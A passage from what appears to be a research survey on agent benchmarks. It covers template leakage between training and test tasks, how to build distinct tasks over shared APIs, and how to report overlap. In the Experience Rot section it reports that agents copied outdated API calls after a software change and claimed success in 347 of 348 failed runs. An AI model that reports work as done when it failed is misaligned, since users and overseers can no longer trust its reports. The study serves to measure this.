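With narrow experience, MemP and EvoSkill gained about 14 points on the training tasks, but on the test tasks they gained almost nothing or lost points. Diverse experience produced better test results on average, but most of that advantage came from Hermes and Codex. Using experience from different models also helped. Instructions based on runs by several models led to 73.1% accuracy on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for instructions based on a single model's runs.

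### Familiar requests after a change in the software

The realism defence also assumes that the software stays the same. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it changes. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in versions that differ in one detail. For example, the field for an event's participants is called `attendees` in one version of the calendar and `guests` in the other.

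An agent first completed a task on one version, then received a similar request on either the same version or the other one. The services returned no error for outdated calls. For example, if the agent used `attendees` on a calendar version that used `guests`, the calendar stored an event without participants.

The experiment used six models, and agents could always find the current documentation with one search. On the changed version of the software, the success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task of the same kind to 33% after three and 26% after ten. When the software had not changed, the success rate was 97% to 100%. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded on 88% to 100% of comparable tasks.

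The experienced agents usually copied their earlier call. Agents with one earlier task searched the documentation before making a change in only 4% of runs, and agents with ten never did. Some agents wrote `attendees` even though the definition they were shown listed `guests`. In the main experiment with complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 runs that failed after a change.

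A test with familiar requests and unchanged software would have missed large differences between the models. With tool definitions that listed the current fields, or the current allowed range where only a number's meaning had changed, all six models scored 100% when their experience was still valid. After the software changed, MiniMax-M3 scored 5% and Qwen3.8-Flash scored 100%, because Qwen checked the stored result after each change it made and corrected its mistakes. When Xu and colleagues told all the agents to do the same, average success rose from 46% to 91%, but the agents needed 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 when their experience was valid.

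These figures probably overstate the problem for software that rejects outdated calls, since an error message would prompt many agents to look again. The services were also small and artificial. The final request was always of a familiar kind, so the experiment tested changed APIs but not new templates. Still, the result undermines the assumption that more practice on a repetitive job always makes an agent more reliable at it.

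### Which future tasks the claim concerns

Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, borrows a rule from clinical trials, where researchers must state which population a result describes. Readers of an agent benchmark can similarly ask which future tasks a claim covers, and whether the test tasks differ from the training tasks in the same way that those future tasks will differ from the agent's past experience.

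The shop's test should represent next month's requests. The most faithful version would train the agent on older requests and test it on newer ones, with each request as frequent as it was in reality. It would include the repeats, as well as any new kinds of request and software changes that occurred during that time. The agent should also have the same amount of past experience as it will have on the job, which may be none if it is newly installed.

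Patel and colleagues asked a broader question about learning APIs from demonstrations, covering anything a user might want from an API, including requests unlike the demonstrations. Their instance-level split can't answer that question because it simulates a job in which the same kinds of request recur.

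## How to build benchmarks with distinct tasks over shared APIs

Patel and colleagues wanted to see their methods tried on distinctive tasks that use the same APIs. Such a benchmark would show whether an agent can put familiar functions to new uses, which a random split of templated tasks cannot. It has to meet two conditions:

- Coverage: every function that a test task needs also occurs in the training tasks.
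- Distinctness: no test task repeats both the goal and the sequence of calls of a training task.

The goal is the request with its names, dates and other values blanked out. The sequence is the list of function names in the order they are called, with calls repeated in a loop listed once. Cancelling three meetings with Carlos and cancelling eight with Yuki therefore have the same goal and the same sequence. A random split usually meets the coverage condition but not the distinctness condition, and holding out a whole app does the reverse.

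### A worked example with six functions

Suppose an office assistant has three functions that look something up and three that change something. A benchmark maker can pair each look-up with each change, which gives nine kinds of task, and hold out three of them:

| Where the information is | `cancel_order` | `send_email` | `create_event` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_orders` | Training: cancel Dana's order for a lamp | Training: email Omar the delivery date of his order | Test: put the delivery of my desk in the calendar |
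| `search_emails` | Test: cancel the order whose number is in Omar's last email | Training: forward Lena's last invoice to Priya | Training: add the course that Lena announced by email |
| `search_events` | Training: cancel the catering order listed under Friday's lunch | Test: email Priya the time of our next meeting | Training: book a follow-up a week after my last meeting with Priya |

Every row and every column has two training tasks, so each function occurs twice in training and the coverage condition holds. Each cell has its own sequence of calls, and no cell holds both a training and a test task, so the test tasks are distinct. Knowing what each function does is enough to solve the three test tasks, but copying a whole training solution and swapping the names will fail on all of them.

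The same check rules out other candidates. "Cancel Ravi's order for a chair" repeats the lamp task with new values. "Move Friday's lunch to Monday" needs a function for changing events, which no training task uses. "Email Lena the price of her order" is a borderline case because it has the same sequence as the task about Omar's delivery date but a different goal. It passes the check as worded, but it is better to leave it out of a test for copying, since an agent could solve it by changing one detail of a copied solution.

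Training tasks should cover the parameters that the test tasks need, as well as the functions. If only the test tasks require filtering `find_orders` by status, the agent has to use a parameter it didn't need in training, even though the function is familiar. Training tasks should also cover required formats, such as the "#" in τ-bench's order numbers.

The three test tasks are still fairly similar to the training tasks. Cancelling the order named in Omar's email is much like cancelling the catering order named in the calendar, except that the agent finds the order number in a different place. A request such as "If Omar's order arrives while I'm away, cancel it and let him know" is less similar, because it combines four functions and requires a decision. In a larger benchmark, compound divergence could measure how unfamiliar such combinations are.

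### AppWorld

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) is the most complete benchmark of this kind. Its nine simulated apps have 457 functions, and two helper apps supply the user's details and the documentation. According to *Position* (2026), a task uses 9.5 functions on average and at most 26, and later calls often depend on the output of earlier ones. Two tasks can therefore share many functions and still require quite different plans.

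The three variants of each scenario stay in the same set, but papers report different numbers of scenarios. *ProST* (2025) reports 250 scenarios and 750 tasks, with 105 tasks for training and 60 for development. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* reports 244 scenarios, with 90 tasks for training and 57 for development. Its stated total of 722 tasks is probably a misprint, because its sets add up to 732, which is three times 244. Both papers report 168 and 417 tasks for the two test sets, so the discrepancy affects only the training and development sets.

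AppWorld's normal test set keeps scenarios distinct, but it may not fully meet the coverage condition. The 90 training tasks come from 30 scenarios. If each scenario used the average of 9.5 functions and shared none with the others, they would cover 285 of the 457 functions. The real number is probably well below that, because every scenario needs the same functions for logging in and reporting completion. Some normal test tasks may therefore need functions that no training task uses. The agent can look these up in the documentation, but then the test measures both how well it reads documentation and how well it reuses experience. Evaluators could check for this gap by comparing the functions that successful runs call in each set.

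Having the challenge set as well is useful because it adds unknown apps, although its tasks are also more complex.

AppWorld reports the share of tasks an agent completes and the share of scenarios in which it completes all three variants. The second score excludes scenarios in which the agent passes one variant only because that variant's values happen to suit a faulty plan. In the best single-demonstration result described earlier, GPT-4o completed 64% of the tasks and all three variants in 45% of the scenarios. If its successes on the variants were independent, the second figure would be about 26% (0.64³), so an agent that solves one variant usually solves the others. By a rough estimate of the design effect, the 168 normal test tasks provide about as much information as 90 unrelated ones.

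The all-variants score alone can't reveal leakage. If an instance-level split put some variants of a scenario in training and others in the test set, an agent could learn the plan from the training variants and pass every test variant. AppWorld avoids this through the way it splits tasks.

### Gym-Anything's similarity graph

When a benchmark has no template labels, someone has to decide which tasks are too similar. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, used a language model for this in CUA-World, a collection of about 12,000 tasks in 200 software applications. Language models also wrote the tasks, so the collection had no list of templates to start from. The method has five steps:

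1. Pair up all tasks within the same application.
2. Ask a language model to put each pair into one of eight categories.
3. Treat each task as a point in a graph, and draw a line, or edge, between two tasks if the model rated them 4 or higher.
4. Find the connected components, which are groups of tasks linked directly or through other tasks.
5. Put each whole component in either the training or the test set, then check that no edge crosses between them.

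The main text describes the assignment in step 5 as random. The appendix describes a program that starts with the largest component and places each one in whichever set is furthest from its target size. Under either method, no pair that the model flagged can be split between sets.

| Rating | Relation between the two tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Unrelated, or only a loosely similar theme | About 5,000 |
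| 3 | Some shared steps but different goals | About 427,000 |
| 4 | Nearly interchangeable: knowing one directly helps with the other | 1,354 |
| 5 | The same task in other words | 517 |
| 6 | Duplicates | 197 |
| 7 or 8 | One task contains the other | 779 |

The boundary between 3 and 4 suits a benchmark with shared APIs. Two tasks may both search the calendar and delete events, as long as their purposes differ. The Carlos and Yuki tasks should score a 4 or 5 as a pair, while the Carlos task paired with a request to delete the shorter of two overlapping meetings should score a 3.

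Only 0.65% of the pairs scored 4 or higher, but this understates how common near-copies were. Of the 10,618 components, 94.3% contained a single task. The rest contained roughly 2,100 tasks, or about 17% of the collection, in groups of two or more. For most of the test tasks from these groups, a random split would have put a very similar task in training. The overlap would still have been far below that of a random split of WorkBench, where it is nearly complete. One reason is that the model writing the tasks was given all earlier instructions for the same application, and a filter then removed instructions with very similar meanings.

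#### Errors by the judge

Aggarwal and colleagues report that a manual check found several false alarms and very few missed near-copies, but they give no error rates. Missed pairs are more serious than false alarms because they put near-copies on both sides of the split. The judge's instructions reserved ratings of 4 and above for pairs in which the tasks are truly interchangeable or one contains the other, which makes misses more likely. If only 0.5% of the pairs rated 3 were near-copies, the judge would have missed about 2,100, compared with the 2,847 it flagged.

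A random sample of pairs is a poor way to find such errors. If people checked 300 pairs rated 3 and found no near-copies, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or more than 4,000 pairs. It would be more efficient to have people compare each test task with the few training tasks most similar to it, as measured by embeddings or API calls.

The method also compares tasks only within one application. For instance, CUA-World lists two environments for the image editor GIMP, so the same photo edit could appear in both without the judge comparing the two tasks. When all of a benchmark's apps share one set of APIs, the evaluator should compare all tasks with one another.

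#### Chains of similar tasks

Connected components can also group tasks that have little in common. "Cancel Omar's order" and "Email Omar his refund amount" are both part of "Cancel Omar's order and email him the refund amount". If the judge links each short task to the long one, all three go on the same side of the split, even though the short ones differ. Longer chains of links could put much of a benchmark in one component, leaving the evaluator no useful way to divide it.

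Chains are rare in CUA-World because tasks have only about 0.5 edges each on average. In a graph with randomly placed edges, one very large component starts to form when the average exceeds one edge per task. In a benchmark with 1,000 tasks over the same APIs, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of pairs would give each task about one false edge, so false alarms alone could bring the graph to that threshold. Real similarity graphs aren't random, so the threshold is only a guide.

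If a large component forms, people can check the edges that hold it together and delete the false ones. If a real task links two otherwise separate groups, as the longer request about Omar's order does, dropping that task harms the benchmark less than merging the groups. Raising the threshold to 5 would also break up chains, but it would miss the nearly interchangeable tasks that matter most for leakage.

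Aggarwal and colleagues' method does not check coverage. Their agents use a mouse and keyboard, so there is no list of functions to compare. A benchmark built on APIs could add the check after step 5 and swap components between the training and test sets until the training tasks use every function that the test tasks use.

### Cheaper repairs to existing benchmarks

If a benchmark's tasks already have template labels, it can be split by template without creating new tasks. In VisualWebArena, the agent works from screenshots to complete browser tasks on a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) divided the benchmark's templates within each website, so the agent trained on every site but not on any test template. They used 437 tasks for training and 201 for testing.

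The test covers a narrower range of tasks than the benchmark. Che and colleagues ran many attempts in parallel on the same websites, so they left out tasks that would have changed the sites for other attempts, such as placing orders and publishing posts. Only lookup tasks remained. Resetting the software after every attempt would avoid this restriction but take more computing time.

With this split, an agent can't improve on the test by practising its templates. Che and colleagues trained one agent to predict the next page and rewarded it at random, and the number of test tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80. Some of that gain may be chance, but it suggests that training can improve an agent's behaviour in general, for example by making it repeat itself less, without teaching it anything about the tasks. A study of leakage in trained agents should therefore include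 a control group that gets the same amount of training without the near-copies.

#### Filtering what the agent may look up

If an agent has a memory of past tasks, the evaluator can keep the existing train-test split and hide near-copies of the current task from the agent. *FocusMem* (2026) describes a web agent that searches a bank of 25,737 past trajectories. Some came from a collection whose tasks were based on two of the test benchmarks, so the bank could overlap with the test tasks. Before each search, the system removes every trajectory that has the same task number, the same annotated instance, or the same instruction after blanking out the values. The researchers applied the same rule when they chose trajectories for training.

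The third match compares blanked-out text, so it misses reworded near-copies. Even after filtering, the agent still depended on trajectories that suited the particular task. In a test on 100 decisions, replacing the retrieved trajectories with others from the same domain removed most of their benefit.

Running the agent on the same test tasks with the filter on and with it off compares clean and overlapping pools, as proposed earlier for the study by Patel and colleagues. When the filter hides a trajectory, the next most similar one should replace it, so that the agent has the same amount of experience in both runs.

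#### Grouping tasks by the documents they need

*SENTINEL* splits τ-Knowledge so that tasks requiring the same documents stay together. This works without template labels as long as the benchmark records which documents each task needs. To balance difficulty, Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks into those that earlier agents had never solved, those they had solved less than half the time, and the rest. The test tasks are therefore less likely to be harder as well as new. With only 40 test tasks, though, the 95% margin of error on a success rate of 60% is about 15 percentage points.

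#### Hand-written tests beside generated ones

A benchmark maker can also keep the generated test and add a small one that people write without the templates. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for translating engineering requirements into logical formulas, with tools for converting units and times. This task is simpler than those in most agent benchmarks. A requirement might be that an aircraft must exceed a certain altitude and speed within half an hour. The benchmark has 28,880 examples generated from templates and about 200 that people wrote in English and Chinese.

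The table gives the percentage of formulas that exactly matched the reference. Only the two ReasonSTL models trained on the generated examples.

| Model | Generated, English | Generated, Chinese | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51 | 47 | 54 |
| ReasonSTL without tools or reasoning | 42 | 33 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 26 | 27 | 53 |

The templates may have given the trained model an advantage, even though its score didn't fall on the hand-written test. Its lead over the best untrained model shrank from 20 points in both languages to 1. The hand-written examples were apparently much easier for the untrained models, while the trained model gained little from the easier examples.

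ReasonSTL had learned the benchmark's notation, which probably explains much of its original lead over Claude. Knowing the notation helps with exact matching but doesn't mean that the model understood the requirements better. When people checked 100 of the generated English examples and accepted any formula with the right meaning, both models scored 53%. A hand-written test is therefore most informative when the evaluator also runs models that never saw the templates.

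### What distinct tasks cost

#### Fewer independent tasks

Holding out whole templates makes the results less precise because of the design effect, and writing more instances of the same templates improves precision only slightly. A fixed budget should therefore go towards writing more templates. Two or three instances of each, as in AppWorld, are enough to test consistency.

#### Expensive authoring

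A new template requires realistic data, a starting state and a checker that accepts every correct solution. Building these can take a lot of work. *ProST* reports that AppWorld has 101 database tables with 370,000 rows, and 1,780 tests just for the simulated apps.

Language models make it cheaper to write tasks. For each application in CUA-World, an agent wrote and tried out about five tasks, and a cheaper model used them as examples to write 75 more. Filters then reduced the total from about 16,000 to 12,000. The agent's own tasks also needed checking. One task required counting certain network requests and saving the number, but its instruction gave the correct answer, 19, as an example of the format.

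Errors in checkers can be harder to notice. Wang and colleagues replayed 2,572 failed runs on τ-Knowledge and found tasks that no correct agent could pass. For instance, the function for closing an account saves an optional reason, but the answer key had none, so any agent that gave a reason failed. Errors like this lower scores on new templates, which could look like a lack of generalization.

#### Harder tasks or newer ones

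An agent may do worse on new templates because they are unfamiliar or because they are harder. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it can be to tell these causes apart. Its agents use diagnostic tools to improve machine-learning programs. Of the test tasks, 25 reuse training templates with new data, and 10 have data sources or prediction targets that don't occur in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

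| Model | Familiar templates | New sources or targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 24.8 | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 52.4 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 35.6 | 31.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, after training | 69.2 | 48.0 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, not trained on the tasks | 61.2 | 46.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, not trained on the tasks | 62.4 | 43.0 | 19.4 |

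The trained Qwen3.5-35B did 21 points worse on the new tasks, but this drop alone doesn't show that it depends strongly on familiar templates, because Claude, which had no training on them, did 19 points worse. Training accounts for about 2 points of the drop if Claude is the baseline, and about 17 if the baseline is the same Qwen model before training. The untrained Qwen model is the more natural baseline, but it failed most tasks in both sets, so the new tasks may be harder than its small drop suggests. Claude's overall success rate is closer to the trained model's.

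Training raised the larger model's score by 33.6 points on familiar templates and 17 on new tasks, and the smaller model's by 27.6 and 16. The gain on new tasks was therefore about half the gain on familiar templates, but this is a rough estimate because ten new tasks are too few to represent everything an agent might encounter.

The rotation suggested earlier for AndroidWorld, in which each template is new to one agent and familiar to another, would avoid much of this problem. If rotation requires too many resources, a reasonable substitute is to balance the familiar and new templates by the success rates of several untrained agents, as in the τ-Knowledge split.

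#### Functions that disappear from training

Moving a template to the test set can remove the only training examples of a function, which lowers the success rate for reasons unrelated to copying. Patel and colleagues' splitting algorithm, which handles one function at a time, would prevent this if it assigned whole templates instead of single tasks. A final check should confirm coverage, since the templates a later function needs may already have been assigned for an earlier one.

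If only one template uses a function, the benchmark maker has to keep that template in training or write another that uses the same function. The first option leaves the function untested. Some evaluators may prefer to put the template in a separate test set for unfamiliar functions, much as AppWorld does for unfamiliar apps.

### What to report

Existing guidance doesn't require benchmark makers to disclose template overlap. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in 2025, has items on contamination and on the score of a trivial agent, but none on templates shared between training and test tasks. A private test set made from the same templates as the public training set would guard against contamination in the usual sense, but every test template would still appear in the training set.

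Reporting how much the training and test sets overlap, and the definition of a template used to measure this, is more informative than stating that the sets are disjoint. *EMMA* (2026), a paper on memory for teams of agents, states that no training task appears in any test set, which is true of its split of the reasoning benchmark BBEH-mini. But that split takes 4 training and 16 test examples from each of the benchmark's 23 categories, so every category appears in both sets. The paper also describes a useful safeguard, in which the program that loads the tasks compares them with a stored fingerprint and does not run if the split has changed.

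Evaluators should give separate scores for seen and unseen templates, as Huang and colleagues do with ALFWorld's two test sets. They should also run the baseline that replays the nearest training trajectory with the new names swapped in. On distinct tasks, it should score little better than a program that does nothing. If it does well, the training set still contains near-copies of test tasks.

Confidence intervals should treat the template as the unit of sampling. One way is to draw templates at random with replacement, keep all the tasks and runs of each template drawn, recalculate the score, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval. Che and colleagues split VisualWebArena by template but resampled individual tasks, and reported an interval of 1 to 19 tasks for the gain. Resampling templates could well have produced a wider interval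 that included zero. The method needs enough templates with both successes and failures. In the study of failure prediction, Zhao gave no such interval for SWE-agent because so few of its tasks had a successful run.

With invented numbers, a report on a benchmark the size of WorkBench could look like this:

| | Seen templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Templates / test tasks | 48 / 144 | 21 / 210 |
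| Template overlap | 100% | 0% |
| Success of a program that does nothing | 18% | 17% |
| Success of copying the nearest example | 46% | 19% |
| Success of the agent with documentation only | 40% | 38% |
| Success of the agent with demonstrations | 60% | 50% |

Here the demonstrations add 20 points on seen templates and 12 on new ones. The agent with documentation scores about the same on both sets, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain much of the 8-point gap. The gap is an estimate of how much near-copies contributed. The 12-point gain is the better guide to how much demonstrations would help with new kinds of task over the same APIs.
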